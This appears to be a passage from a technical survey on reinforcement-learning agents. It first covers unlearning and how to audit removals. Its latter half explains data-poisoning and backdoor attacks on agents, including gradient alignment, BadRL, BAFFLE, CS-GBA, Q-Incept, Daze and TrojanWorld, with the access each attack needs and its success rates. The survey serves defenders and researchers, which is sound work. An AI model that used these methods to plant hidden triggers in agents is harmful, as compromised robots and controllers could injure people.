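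The closest unlearning results come from TrajDeleter, where final training on retained data didn't reverse the removal. But those data excluded the deleted trajectories, so the agent had little chance to relearn them. Fine-tuning on retained data alone had removed little, probably because nothing in those data contradicted the deleted trajectories. The two-room experiment fits that explanation, since the network lost the behaviour it had learned in the first room while learning the opposite behaviour in the second.

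### Learners that discard old data

Foley and colleagues trained their agents with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that recently turned out better than expected. Such methods normally discard records once the policy that produced them is out of date, so Foley and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to keep making new alterations, fitted to the current policy, for as long as training lasts. They infer this from how the method works, and didn't stop the attack partway to measure how quickly its effect faded.

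Discarding the records also doesn't undo the updates already made with them. Later clean batches have to do that, and they may do it poorly for a target state that never appears in training. The owner of a policy-gradient agent has no store of old target records to clean out, but has to supply both altered and retained experience throughout the removal instead of editing a stored data set once.

### Why training on the agent's own behaviour forgets less

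Training is on-policy when the data come from the current policy, as in policy-gradient methods. Several recent studies compare it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers or actions from another source. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning preserved older skills much better than supervised fine-tuning did, with similar gains on the new task.

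Shenfeld and colleagues found that the loss of old skills depended on how far the policy had moved from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a small image-classification task, and 71% in the language models. On-policy training tends to keep the distance small. For example, a question might have two correct answers, and the model might give the first 60% of the time and the second 10%. Sampling from the model mostly produces the first, so training strengthens an answer that was already likely. A supplied answer may be the second, which requires a much larger change. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels closest to the original model, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

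Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also traced the advantage to on-policy data. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most of their tests. Training on answers generated once by the original model didn't prevent forgetting, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. But in their simulations, when the policy could represent only one cluster of behaviour, supervised training lost less of the old behaviour than reinforcement learning did (0.64 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1). The order reversed when the policy could represent two clusters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that supervised forgetting depends heavily on how well the teacher's answers suit the student.

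*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the forgetting to "confident conflicts", where a model is sure of one output but the training data contain another. Leaving these conflicts out of training nearly eliminated the forgetting. Unlearning consists largely of such conflicts, because the owner wants the agent to abandon choices it is sure about, so the owner can only limit their number. Mixing in retained experience should also help. In the simplified model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised training on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, and replaying old data can prevent this.

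None of these studies attempted unlearning, and on-policy training does not guarantee that an agent retains what it has learned. The agent that lost Room 7 also learned on-policy, but it never visited that room while following its own policy.

### What to plot during a removal

An owner should plot four quantities against training steps: the return in the unaltered target environment, the return in each retained environment, the Q-values for a fixed sample of states from the target and retained environments, and the number of visits to each region. The patterns in the table follow from the mechanisms above and can guide diagnosis, but only some have appeared in experiments.

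| Failure | Target return | Retained return | Q-values | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The removal has no effect | Stays high | Steady | All actions in a target state fall together, so the best one stays best | Unchanged |
| The change spreads to earlier states | Falls | Falls on routes into the target | Change next to the target first, then further back | Move away from the target, or towards it if its value is inflated |
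| Interference through shared parameters | Falls | Falls in environments that resemble the target | Change in similar states at once, whatever their distance | Little change at first |
| The agent stops reaching retained states | Falls | Steady from the usual start, low in tests that begin in the neglected states | Drift in the neglected states | Drop before the return does |
| The agent relearns the target | Recovers | Steady | The old best action regains its lead | Rise again in the target |

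The fourth failure is easy to miss. Wołczyk and colleagues detected it by testing agents directly in Room 7 and, in the dungeon game NetHack, by starting episodes where an expert program had first entered a level. An owner should likewise test the agent directly in every part of the retained context that it could stop reaching.

Q-values often give the earliest warning, because the estimates can get worse for some time before the agent's choices change. Liu and colleagues measure this by computing the squared TD error on a sample of stored records before and after an update, then averaging the changes. A positive average means the update increased the error overall. In 360 agents with target networks, trained on CartPole or on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up from rest to reach a goal, high values were associated with large drops in performance. They used the worst tenth of training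 periods instead of the average, since a few bad periods can destabilise an agent. They also found that curves averaged over many runs looked normal while individual runs were unstable, so plotting each run separately can reveal instability that the average hides.

For a removal, the sample should contain only retained records. Even then, the TD error can be close to zero when the estimates are wrong, because once a false value has spread from T back to U, the estimate for U agrees with the estimate for T. Only measuring returns with the true rewards can detect this.

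If an agent outputs action probabilities, its owner can also track the KL divergence between successive policies on retained states. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows for language models that, when updates are small, this divergence approximately bounds how much each update can worsen performance on an earlier task.

If the agent keeps learning after the removal, the owner has to keep testing it in the target. Flat performance there is weak evidence that the removal will last if the agent hasn't been visiting the target. In Room 7, the agent's performance showed no recovery for 20 million steps, then began to improve as soon as the agent returned.

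## Checking that the target is forgotten and the rest is kept

An agent can perform badly in the target context and still behave differently from a retrained agent, or reveal what it learned in that context. An auditor therefore needs to know what the owner means by "forgotten" before choosing a test. The tests that take the least effort come first, since an agent that fails them needs no further checking.

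### Returns and steps

The auditor first runs the old and new agents in the unaltered target environment and every retained one, and records the return and number of steps per episode. This tests whether the new agent performs worse in the target environment and whether over-unlearning has occurred in the retained ones. It doesn't test whether the new agent matches a retrained one or what an observer could learn from the new agent.

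The auditor should repeat the removal on several agents trained from different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights, and it can affect the score as much as the removal does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, trained simulated robots to push a T-shaped block to a goal by copying demonstrations, some of which aimed at the wrong goal. Three robots trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 52.4%, 58.0% and 63.2% of attempts. Five trained without the misleading ones succeeded in 64.4% to 76.8%. The averages differ by 14.8 points, but an auditor with one robot of each kind could have seen a difference of only 1.2. More attempts would only have measured those same two robots more precisely.

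Extra training also changes the success rate. When Li and colleagues briefly continued training the three robots on the accurate demonstrations, without trying to remove anything, the robots' success rates changed by +1.2, −1.2 and −6.4 points. A change of a few points after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the removal caused it.

### The truth ratio

A low return doesn't show which of the agent's choices got worse. Ye and colleagues measure this with a truth ratio, calculated along a trajectory in the target environment:

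truth ratio = sum over states of the average probability of a wrong action / sum over states of the probability of the right action

The right action is the one that takes the agent closest to its destination. The table gives the ratio for three policies with four actions, assuming the same probabilities in every state.

| Policy | Right action | Each wrong action | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
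| Competent | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.059 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Almost always wrong | 0.01 | 0.33 | 33 |

A ratio near 1 is better evidence of lost knowledge than a ratio of 33. The last policy has forgotten the most if forgetting means performing badly, but an observer can reverse its choices by picking the least likely action in each state. An observer can't do this with the random policy.

Ye and colleagues reply that their methods add randomness. They say that decremental fine-tuning leaves some action choices unconnected to the rewards, and that poisoning also changes the transitions the agent learns from. The truth ratio can help check this, because a ratio far above 1 would mean that the finished policy systematically avoids the right action, however much randomness went into training it.

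A ratio of 1 isn't conclusive either. Suppose an agent always takes the right action in one state out of four and never takes it in the other three. The average probabilities of a wrong action add up to 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the probabilities of the right action also add up to 1, so the ratio is 1 even though the policy isn't random. The auditor should therefore check the probabilities in each state.

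The result also depends on how the auditor defines the right action. Near a wall, the best move may briefly lead away from the destination, and on open ground, two moves may be equally good. If a competent agent gives each of two equally good moves a probability of 0.45 and the auditor counts only one as right, the ratio is 0.41 instead of about 0.06. The auditor can avoid both errors by taking the right actions from a well-trained agent's Q-values and accepting ties.

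### Forget quality depends on the reference agent

Ye and colleagues turn these ratios into a score called forget quality. For each agent, they calculate one ratio from the first step of a trajectory, another from the first two steps, and so on. They then use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the unlearned agent's ratios with a reference agent's. For every possible value, the test compares the share of each agent's ratios that fall below it and takes the largest gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Ye and colleagues treat a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting.

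A high p-value means only that the test failed to find a difference. With 10 independent ratios per agent, a gap of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.17, which most researchers would call insignificant. With 100 per agent, the same gap has a p-value below one in a billion, so an owner could raise forget quality just by using a shorter trajectory. The ratios also aren't independent, because each one includes all the earlier steps, so the p-values are unreliable even as a test for differences. To show that two agents are alike, an auditor should set the largest acceptable difference in advance, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

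The choice of reference agent matters even more. Ye and colleagues expect an unlearned agent to have a high truth ratio, like an agent that has never seen the target environment. But their retrained agent had never seen that environment and still performed well there, so its ratio should have been low. Their other reference agent, which they trained to fail in the target environment, should have a high ratio. An unlearned agent cannot resemble both. Resembling the agent trained to fail is evidence of poor performance, while resembling the retrained agent is evidence that the unlearned agent behaves as if it had never had the data.

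*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly uses two references for different purposes. A retrained model is the reference for removing training data, and the original model establishes that the target was there to remove. The survey also notes that retraining is random, so a single retrained agent is a poor standard. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) makes a more direct comparison for a deep Q-learning agent by checking how often the unlearned agent and a retrained one disagree, separately on deleted and retained samples.

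### Environment inference

Ye and colleagues also test what an observer could find out about the target. Their observer knows the possible states and actions, the rewards and the agent's policy, and tries to reconstruct the transition function, which in a grid world amounts to drawing the map. The reconstruction uses a genetic search:

1. The search generates a set of random maps.
2. It scores each map by how well the map explains the agent's policy.
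3. It combines parts of high-scoring maps and changes a few of the next states at random.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the map with the highest score.

On a 5 by 5 grid, the search recovered about 50% of the map before decremental fine-tuning, with 12 entries wrong, and 20% afterwards, with 20 wrong.

This attack is weak. It recovered only half the map from an unprotected agent, so its failure after the removal is little evidence of what a better attack could do. Ye and colleagues say they use the search to check the removal, not to demonstrate an adversary's abilities.

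The search also looks for a map on which the agent's choices make sense, so it will give wrong results for an agent trained to fail. But an observer who knows about the removal could look for the map on which those choices are worst. The drop to 20% may even help, because if every square is either free or blocked, 20% is much worse than guessing, and reversing every answer would recover 80% of the map.

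An auditor should therefore adapt the search to the removal method and also run it on agents retrained without the target. The unlearned agent passes if the search recovers no more about the target from it than from the retrained agents.

### How TrajAuditor decides

When a contributor asks for the removal of her trajectories, the auditor needs to know whether they still influence the agent. TrajAuditor, which Gong and colleagues built to evaluate TrajDeleter, checks one trajectory at a time:

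1. It fine-tunes the original agent on the full data set to create five "shadow agents", all of which have certainly learned from the trajectory.
2. It passes the trajectory's states through each shadow agent and lists the Q-values of the actions that the agent picks. Four rounds with small random changes to the states give 20 lists.
3. It averages the lists and measures the distance of each one from the average.
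4. It measures the same distance for the unlearned agent. If a standard test for outliers finds this distance unusual, TrajAuditor concludes that the trajectory no longer influences the agent.

Making shadow agents by fine-tuning took 97.8% less time than training them from scratch, as an earlier method does. However, the audit needs the original agent and the trajectories that the owner is supposed to delete, so the owner has to keep both until the audit is over, and an outside auditor can't run it without the owner's help.

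Gong and colleagues measured TrajAuditor's error rates on retrained agents, where they knew which trajectories had been used for training. On average, 98.9% of the trajectories it identified as training data were correct, and it identified 80.3% of all the training trajectories. The second figure matters more for checking a deletion, because about one in five remembered trajectories would be reported as forgotten. If TrajAuditor flags 40 of 100 deleted trajectories, the number still remembered is probably nearer 50. The correction would be much larger for PLAS-P on Hopper, where TrajAuditor once identified only 54% of the training trajectories.

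The 98.9% is weak evidence of accuracy because it depends on the share of trajectories that are training data. If 99 out of 100 are, a tool that flags trajectories at random will also be right about 99% of the time. A better measure is how often TrajAuditor flags trajectories that the agent was not trained on. In the earlier retraining results, that rate averaged below 4% in every task.

A more serious weakness is that TrajAuditor checks only whether the agent differs from agents trained on the trajectory, not whether it resembles agents retrained without it. An agent with badly damaged Q-values could therefore pass. Adding the retrained agents as a second reference would fix this.

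Simpler membership tests also need care. Gong and colleagues found that the TD error was almost the same for trajectories inside and outside the training data. It differed clearly only when different policies had collected the two groups, so the test was detecting which policy had collected the data. The ransomware study uses the gap between the Q-values of the agent's two actions, because models are often more confident about data they trained on. An auditor who uses either measure should take comparison samples from the same source as the deleted ones.

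These tests examine only the network's outputs, so they can miss recoverable information in its intermediate layers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing a model's internal representations with a retrained model's. An auditor can also train the unlearned agent briefly on the target and check whether it learns faster than a retrained agent. For language-model agents, *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) leaves both membership tests for whole trajectories and recovery through fine-tuning to future work.

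### A study of robot demonstrations with proper controls

Li and colleagues provide the most thorough example of controls, although their robots learn by imitation, without rewards or Q-values. The main task was to carry a cup to a target. Of 130 human demonstrations, 30 taught the robot to let go in the wrong place, which toppled the target. Li and colleagues compared five conditions, which they fixed in advance:

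- The original policy learned from all 130 demonstrations.
- The retrained policies learned from the 100 good ones, with several seeds to show how much retrained policies differ from each other.
- Plain fine-tuning continued training the original on the good demonstrations, for as long as the removal methods ran.
- Ascent changed the original to increase its prediction error on the unwanted demonstrations.
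- Redirection trained the original to take good actions at the points where the unwanted demonstrations went wrong.

They then measured how far each policy's actions differed from a retrained policy's in the same states, and whether a membership attack could still detect the unwanted demonstrations from the policy's prediction error, or loss. The attack's score is the probability that it ranks an unwanted demonstration as more likely to have been in the training data than one the policy never saw. In theory, a policy that has seen neither should score 0.5, but the retrained policies averaged 0.639 because the test used only 40 demonstrations. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) concludes that for language models, too, a score near chance means nothing until a reference establishes what chance is.

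The next table shows results for ACT, a policy that plans 50 steps at a time. The second column shows how much of the difference in behaviour between the policy and the retrained policies each method removed, measured at the points where the unwanted demonstrations went wrong. The last column is the policy's loss on the unwanted demonstrations divided by the retrained policies' loss.

| Policy | Difference removed | Membership score | Relative loss |
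|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.4% | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Redirection | 24.9% | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Ascent, 200 steps | −57.8% | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Ascent, 400 steps | −182.3% | 0.533 | 1.83 |
| Retrained | 100% | 0.639 | 1 |

In 20 trials on a real robot, redirection succeeded 18 times, compared with 20 for retraining, 9 for fine-tuning, 7 for ascent and 5 for the original policy. Yet the attack still identified the unwanted demonstrations perfectly after redirection. Li and colleagues traced this to redirection having edited only 8.6% of the frames in those demonstrations. On the edited frames, the loss rose to about the retrained policy's level, but on the rest it stayed close to its original value.

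Ascent gave nearly the opposite result. After 200 steps, the policy's membership score was almost the same as the retrained policies', but its behaviour had moved further from theirs. After 400 steps, the score was still unremarkable, although the policy's loss on the unwanted demonstrations was 83% too high. The score doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the ranking of the demonstrations, which can stay the same even if the policy gets worse at all of them.

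Control experiments weakened the evidence for several apparent successes. When Li and colleagues repeated ascent on two more original policies, the membership scores were 0.913 and 0.863, so the attack still detected the unwanted demonstrations. Redirection left the score at 1.000 every time. In trials with π0.5, a much larger robot model, redirection raised the number of successes from 2 to 17 out of 20, but plain fine-tuning raised it to 18, so most of redirection's gain there may have come from extra training on good data.

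Li and colleagues used the block-pushing simulation to test predictions they had written down before training. They expected ascent to remove the membership evidence and make the behaviour less like that of a retrained policy, but it did neither. Ascent raised the loss on the unwanted demonstrations by 40% to 78%, but the membership score moved by at most 0.003 and success changed by no more than chance would explain. They correctly predicted that fine-tuning would change neither measure. They didn't run redirection because only 3.65% of the frames were suitable, below the 5% minimum they had set.

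Fine-tuning also revealed a faulty learning rate in the same simulation. At ten times the rate, fine-tuning did 175 times as much damage to the retained behaviour, so Li and colleagues discarded a set of ascent results from the higher rate.

A final test combined behaviour, membership score and relative loss into one measure of how unusual a policy is, and compared each ACT policy with 19 retrained ones. Every ACT policy was more unusual than all 19, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest possible in this test. The test can be used to reject a claim of deletion but not to prove one, since a policy that passes might still fail against a stronger attack.

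Redirection's improvement of ACT's behaviour is therefore the main positive result that remains after the controls, but its size depends on how many steps are compared. Redirection removes 75.1% of the difference over all 50 planned steps, but 24.9% over the 25 that the robot executes. The robot trials also tested one policy after another, so changes in the equipment over time could have affected the results. There were too few trials for 18 successes against 20 to show that redirection works as well as retraining.

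### An acceptance procedure

An auditor can combine these tests as follows:

1. Before the removal, write down which meaning of forgetting the owner claims, the largest acceptable loss in each retained environment, and the pass mark for every other test.
2. Keep the original agent and the target data under restricted access until the audit ends, then delete them.
3. Prepare agents retrained with different seeds, and copies of the original fine-tuned on retained data for as long as the removal runs. If the requester might be hostile, also remove an equal number of ordinary records for comparison.
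4. Measure returns and steps for several seeds. Reject the removal if any retained environment loses more than the limit.
5. If the owner claims worse performance, check that the return in the target falls by clearly more than it does after plain fine-tuning.
6. If the owner claims a match with retraining, check that the agent's actions, Q-values and membership scores all fall within the retrained agents' range.
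7. If the owner claims that observers can't learn about the target, adapt the attacks to the removal method and check that they find no more than they do in retrained agents. Include an attempt to relearn the target, and report the attacker's access and the amount of training allowed.

Retraining nineteen agents for the comparison would take about an hour in Ye and colleagues' grid world and more than 60 hours in Gong and colleagues' robot tasks. An owner who has trained that many clean agents can deploy one of them, so the full procedure makes most sense as a trial of a removal method that the owner plans to use for many similar requests. Later requests can then go through the quicker tests, with an occasional full audit because ascent's results show that the same method can work differently on another agent.

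## Failures planted by someone who supplies training data

An audit covers only the contexts the auditor thinks to test. Someone who supplies training data can plant a failure in a context that nobody tests, and the agent will still do its ordinary work well. Defenders need to know what access each attack requires so they know which suppliers and systems to check.

An attacker can tie the failure to a state that occurs naturally, such as a particular road junction, or to a trigger, a pattern that someone adds to the agent's observations. Researchers call a failure tied to a trigger a backdoor. If the failure is tied to a junction, the agent will fail there without further action by the attacker. With a backdoor, the attacker needs access again after deployment to get the trigger to the agent's sensors, but can choose when the agent fails.

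### Failures in a naturally occurring state

The minimal-change calculations for rewards and transitions can plant a failure in an ordinary state. Foley and colleagues did it by altering only observations, with a technique called gradient alignment. A gradient lists how quickly a loss rises as each network weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The attacker computes one gradient for the agent's ordinary training loss and another for an adversarial loss, which is low when the agent takes a chosen wrong action in the target state. The attacker then adjusts the training observations to reduce:

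alignment loss = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (|g_train| × |g_adv|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a network has two weights and the adversarial gradient is (3, 4). If clean data give a training gradient of (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and a small training step does not teach the error. If altered images change the training gradient to (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and a small training step teaches the error almost as well as a step of the same size along the adversarial gradient. The recorded actions and rewards are unchanged, so checking them would not reveal the altered images.

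Foley and colleagues tested the attack on two Atari games. In Breakout, where the agent moves a paddle to hit a ball, they changed each colour value by at most 1 out of 255. They report that this was enough to make the agent decisively choose any of the four actions in the target state, where it had no strong existing preference.

Seaquest was harder to attack. The attack again altered a quarter of the observations, but with the limit cut from 8 to 1. It raised the probability of the chosen action to 77.4% for "left", 78.6% for "down and left" and 76.3% for "up and right", but to only 30.1% for "down". The agents that learned "down" still scored 44% less than clean agents in the rest of the game. An owner who knew what a clean agent should score would probably notice a loss that large.

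The attacker must also be able to read the agent's weights throughout training. When Foley and colleagues computed the alterations on one Breakout agent and used them to train another, the second agent never chose the intended action, even though every observation had been altered. It always chose one other action, so the altered data may have distorted its behaviour without giving the attacker control. They suggest that the two agents had different starting weights and were at different stages of training. They consider their assumptions more realistic than assuming control over rewards and actions, but few data suppliers can read a customer's network while it trains.

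Foley and colleagues also used gradient alignment to plant a backdoor. The trigger was a watermark that covered a quarter of the screen and could appear in any state. In Breakout, altering 5% of the observations made the agents choose the attacker's action at least 97% of the time when the watermark was present. The researchers describe the resulting drops in performance as minor. The attack also worked in Seaquest, but it needed larger alterations and lowered the agents' scores when the watermark was absent.

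### Why a trigger is easier to isolate

Changing what an agent does in one state can also change its choices in earlier states that lead there. A trigger avoids much of this problem, because adding it to a state creates a new state that the agent never meets in ordinary use. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) prove in *BadRL* that an attacker can make a chosen action the best one in triggered states while the agent keeps its best behaviour elsewhere. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that each targeted state originally has a single best action. It applies to an agent that learns the optimal policy, so in a neural network, shared weights may still spread some of the damage to other states.

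BadRL poisons an online agent at very few steps. The attacker uses a simulator of the task to estimate Q-values, then gives each state an attack value, which is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the attacker's target action. In Breakout, moving the wrong way might reduce the expected return from 10 to 2 when the ball is about to pass the paddle, but only from 10 to 9.8 when the ball is far away. The attacker poisons states with high attack values by adding a trigger, rewarding the target action and penalising the others. In the main version, the attacker can also force the agent to take the target action during training.

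Cui and colleagues tune the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the network in much the same way as learning the game does, which makes later training on clean data less likely to erase the backdoor. They say the attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm, but this tuning requires gradients from a policy network, so an outsider would need access to the agent's network or a good substitute.

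Poisoning 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout, and 0.002% in Q*bert and Space Invaders, made the agents choose the attacker's action every time they saw the trigger. Their scores were 76% to 100% lower than a clean agent's, although the trigger appeared in fewer than 5% of the states they saw. In tests without the trigger, they kept at least 94% of a clean agent's score. TrojDRL, an earlier attack, lowered the Breakout score by only 3% with the same training budget and twice as many triggered states in testing.

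The poisoning was probably more concentrated than the figure of 0.003% suggests. That figure is a share of the whole training run, and the attack stops once it has used up its budget. The Breakout backdoor worked perfectly after 30,000 training steps, but 0.003% of 30,000 is less than one step. Unless the two counts use different units, the attacker must have concentrated the poisoning near the start. A defender who samples steps evenly across a long run could easily miss it.

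### Poisoned data sets for offline learners

An attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing a data set, without access to anyone's training run. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do this to any of nine offline algorithms.

The attack starts by training an agent on the clean data to minimise return. This agent supplies a harmful action for each state. The attacker then selects some records at random, adds the trigger to the state, replaces the action with the harmful one and attaches a high reward. This false reward stays within the range found in the data, so it doesn't stand out. Lowering the reward for good actions would be less effective, because it would teach the agent trained on the altered data to avoid those actions without teaching it the worst alternative.

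Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the records for three simulated robots and a driving task. Without the trigger, the agents' performance was 3.4% lower on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, average performance fell by 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on Half-Cheetah, 64.7% on Walker2D and 47.4% in the driving task. These percentages use a scale on which the deliberately bad agent scores zero. The drop varied widely between algorithms. On Hopper, an agent trained only to imitate the recorded actions lost 86% of its performance, while one trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value of actions that are rare in the data, lost 48%.

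Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, tried to overcome that caution with half the poisoning budget. They poisoned the 5% of records with the largest TD errors, since those records change the agent's estimates most. Their trigger is a combination of sensor readings that are each normal but rarely occur together, and their harmful actions stay close to actions already in the data. On Walker2D with a CQL agent, choosing records by TD error lowered the triggered return to 452, compared with 2,972 when they chose the same number at random.

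The next table shows how much the results for CQL agents depended on how often the trigger appeared.

| Robot | Return without the trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 |

On Walker2D, the return fell by 87% when the trigger appeared every ten steps, but by only 8% when it appeared half as often. An attacker who could show the trigger only occasionally would achieve little. Zhao and colleagues also found that doubling the budget to 10% cut the Hopper agent's ordinary return from 1,941 to 937, which would reveal the attack. Their tables don't show how much the results varied between training runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

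The two studies had different results on whether consecutive or scattered triggers do more damage. In Gong and colleagues' robot tasks, presenting the trigger for 20 consecutive steps lowered the average return more than presenting it at 100 steps scattered through the episode. Zhao and colleagues usually found the reverse, even when they used BAFFLE. A tester who suspects a particular trigger should therefore try both patterns.

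An attacker can plant a backdoor even when the data set contains no rewards to falsify. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, 2025) studies agents that learn by copying demonstrations and finds that simple edits to the demonstrations can plant one.

### Attacks that keep rewards within their limits

Many online attacks rely on rewards that the environment could never give. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that has two possible first moves. The first earns a reward of 1 at every later step, forever, and the second ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth 99. To make the agent prefer the second by changing only its reward, an attacker would have to offer more than 99 in an environment where rewards never exceed 1. Training code often clips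 rewards to their normal range, which would defeat the attack.

Rathbun and colleagues' own attack, Q-Incept, relabels actions. It selects actions with high estimated returns from the agent's stored experience, adds the trigger to the observations and records the attacker's action in place of the one the agent took. The agent learns that the attacker's action leads to high returns whenever the trigger is present. This is the same change as relabelling "right" as "up" in the first grid world, but only in triggered states. The researchers report success rates of 100% in several environments while keeping rewards within their natural limits.

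*Beware Untrusted Simulators* removes control over rewards altogether. Its attack, Daze, works through the simulator:

1. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state it shows the agent.
2. If the agent responds with the attacker's action, the simulator ignores the action, removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again.
3. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator executes random actions for a few steps.

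Suppose normal play from a state is worth 10 and a few random moves reduce this to 6. In the triggered state, the attacker's action is then worth 10 and every other action 6, so an agent that maximises its true reward learns to choose the attacker's action. This choice is harmless during training because the simulator never carries out the action, but a real robot does.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* proves that, if acting at random is never optimal, the optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears and is also optimal in the unaltered simulator. In three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger in 1% of steps, the agents responded to it with the attacker's action 92% to 99% of the time. In four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, the rate was at least 97.6%. The paper doesn't report how far returns fell, but the attacker's action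 makes the simulated robots fall over or stop moving.

The simulated robot results are less impressive for two reasons. The trigger was an extra entry in the agent's observations that existed only to mark triggered and random steps, so the agent could hardly confuse it with anything else. The earlier attacks used for comparison were designed for tasks with a few discrete actions, and the researchers had to adapt them to continuous control. This adaptation may partly explain the attacks' poor scores, because they did much better in the Atari games.

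The researchers then trained agents on depth-camera images and moved them to real robots. A wheeled robot that normally avoided another vehicle at an intersection accelerated into it when the trigger was present, and a robot waiter swerved and dropped the ball it was carrying. The paper gives no success rate for these physical demonstrations. It calls them the first backdoor attacks to cause harmful behaviour in real robots trained by reinforcement learning, but *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), posted a month earlier, also tested an attack on a real wheeled robot. That attack used printed triggers and assumed that the attacker could influence only some of the robot's observations, which is closer to what an outsider could do.

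### Results and access compared

The table lists the main trigger attacks. Some studies measure the loss of return and others only how often the agent takes the attacker's action, so the results can't be used to rank the attacks. The figures for Q-Incept come from the Atari comparison in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*.

| Attack | Share altered | Control assumed | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
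|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL, Cui and colleagues | 0.002% to 0.003% of steps | Live observations, rewards and actions, plus a simulator | Score 76% to 100% lower | Score at most 6% lower |
| BAFFLE, Gong and colleagues | 10% of records | A fixed data set, including its rewards | Performance 47% to 65% lower on average | 3.4% lower on average |
| CS-GBA, Zhao and colleagues | 5% of records | A fixed data set, including its rewards | Return 39% to 98% lower for CQL agents, with a trigger every ten steps | About 3% lower on Hopper |
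| Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues | 0.3% of steps | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Attacker's action at least 99% of the time | Return up to 27% lower |
| Daze, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* | 0.3% to 1% of steps, plus the random steps | The simulator's observations and transitions, but no rewards | Attacker's action at least 92% of the time | Return up to 11% lower |

The 27% for Q-Incept comes from Pacman, where scores varied so much between runs that the true loss could be much smaller.

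Two attacks from 2026 need control over more than the data. In one, *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a supplier trains a world model and publishes it for others to use. The supplier alters only the model's predictions, so that when a certain physical object comes into view, the agent's unchanged decision-making module prefers the attacker's action. Without the object, the agents kept at least 98.8% of their clean performance. With it, the mean squared difference between their actions and the attacker's was as low as 0.026. The agents could also continue the harmful behaviour after the object had gone, so removing a suspicious object may not stop a failure that has already begun.

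*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) attacks robot models that follow written instructions. It reports that an attacker can make a robot carry out a whole sequence of chosen movements by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations. The method uses the model's internal parameters and combines separately learned changes into one policy, so the attacker apparently has to run the fine-tuning as well as supply the demonstrations.

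### Attacks through other agents and shared training

An attacker may be able to shape the victim's experience without altering its records. For example, Mohammadi and colleagues' attacker controls another agent in the same environment. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a more recent attack of this kind, in which a supplier provides agents or environment components and plants a backdoor through the victim's legitimate interactions with them.

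The trigger can also be another agent's behaviour. *BACKDOORL* (2021) studies two-player competitive games in which a particular sequence of moves by the opponent makes the victim start to lose. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the victim's sensors, because the victim already observes its opponent. *BACKDOORL* also describes an earlier attack on a traffic-control system, where a malicious car triggered the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. Such triggers would be hard to spot, since each move is legal and only the sequence is unusual. Planting the backdoor is harder than triggering it, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* criticises the attack in *BACKDOORL* for assuming complete control over training.

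In federated reinforcement learning, several participants train in their own environments and combine what they learn into a shared policy, without sharing their raw data. This protects privacy but also prevents the others from inspecting a dishonest participant's data. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) show in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* that malicious participants can lower the shared policy's performance by poisoning their own local environments. They prove that their method harms the shared objective and confirm the harm on several standard tasks.

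That result concerns general damage, which honest participants can notice in their own scores. A backdoor might be harder to notice because honest participants never encounter the trigger, so their data don't contradict the backdoor. But if the system averages ten participants' updates equally, a single attacker's update has a tenth of its original effect. The attacker would have to send larger updates, which might stand out, or keep poisoning for longer. Ma, Rathi and Etesami's results don't show which effect is stronger.

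### How realistic the assumptions are

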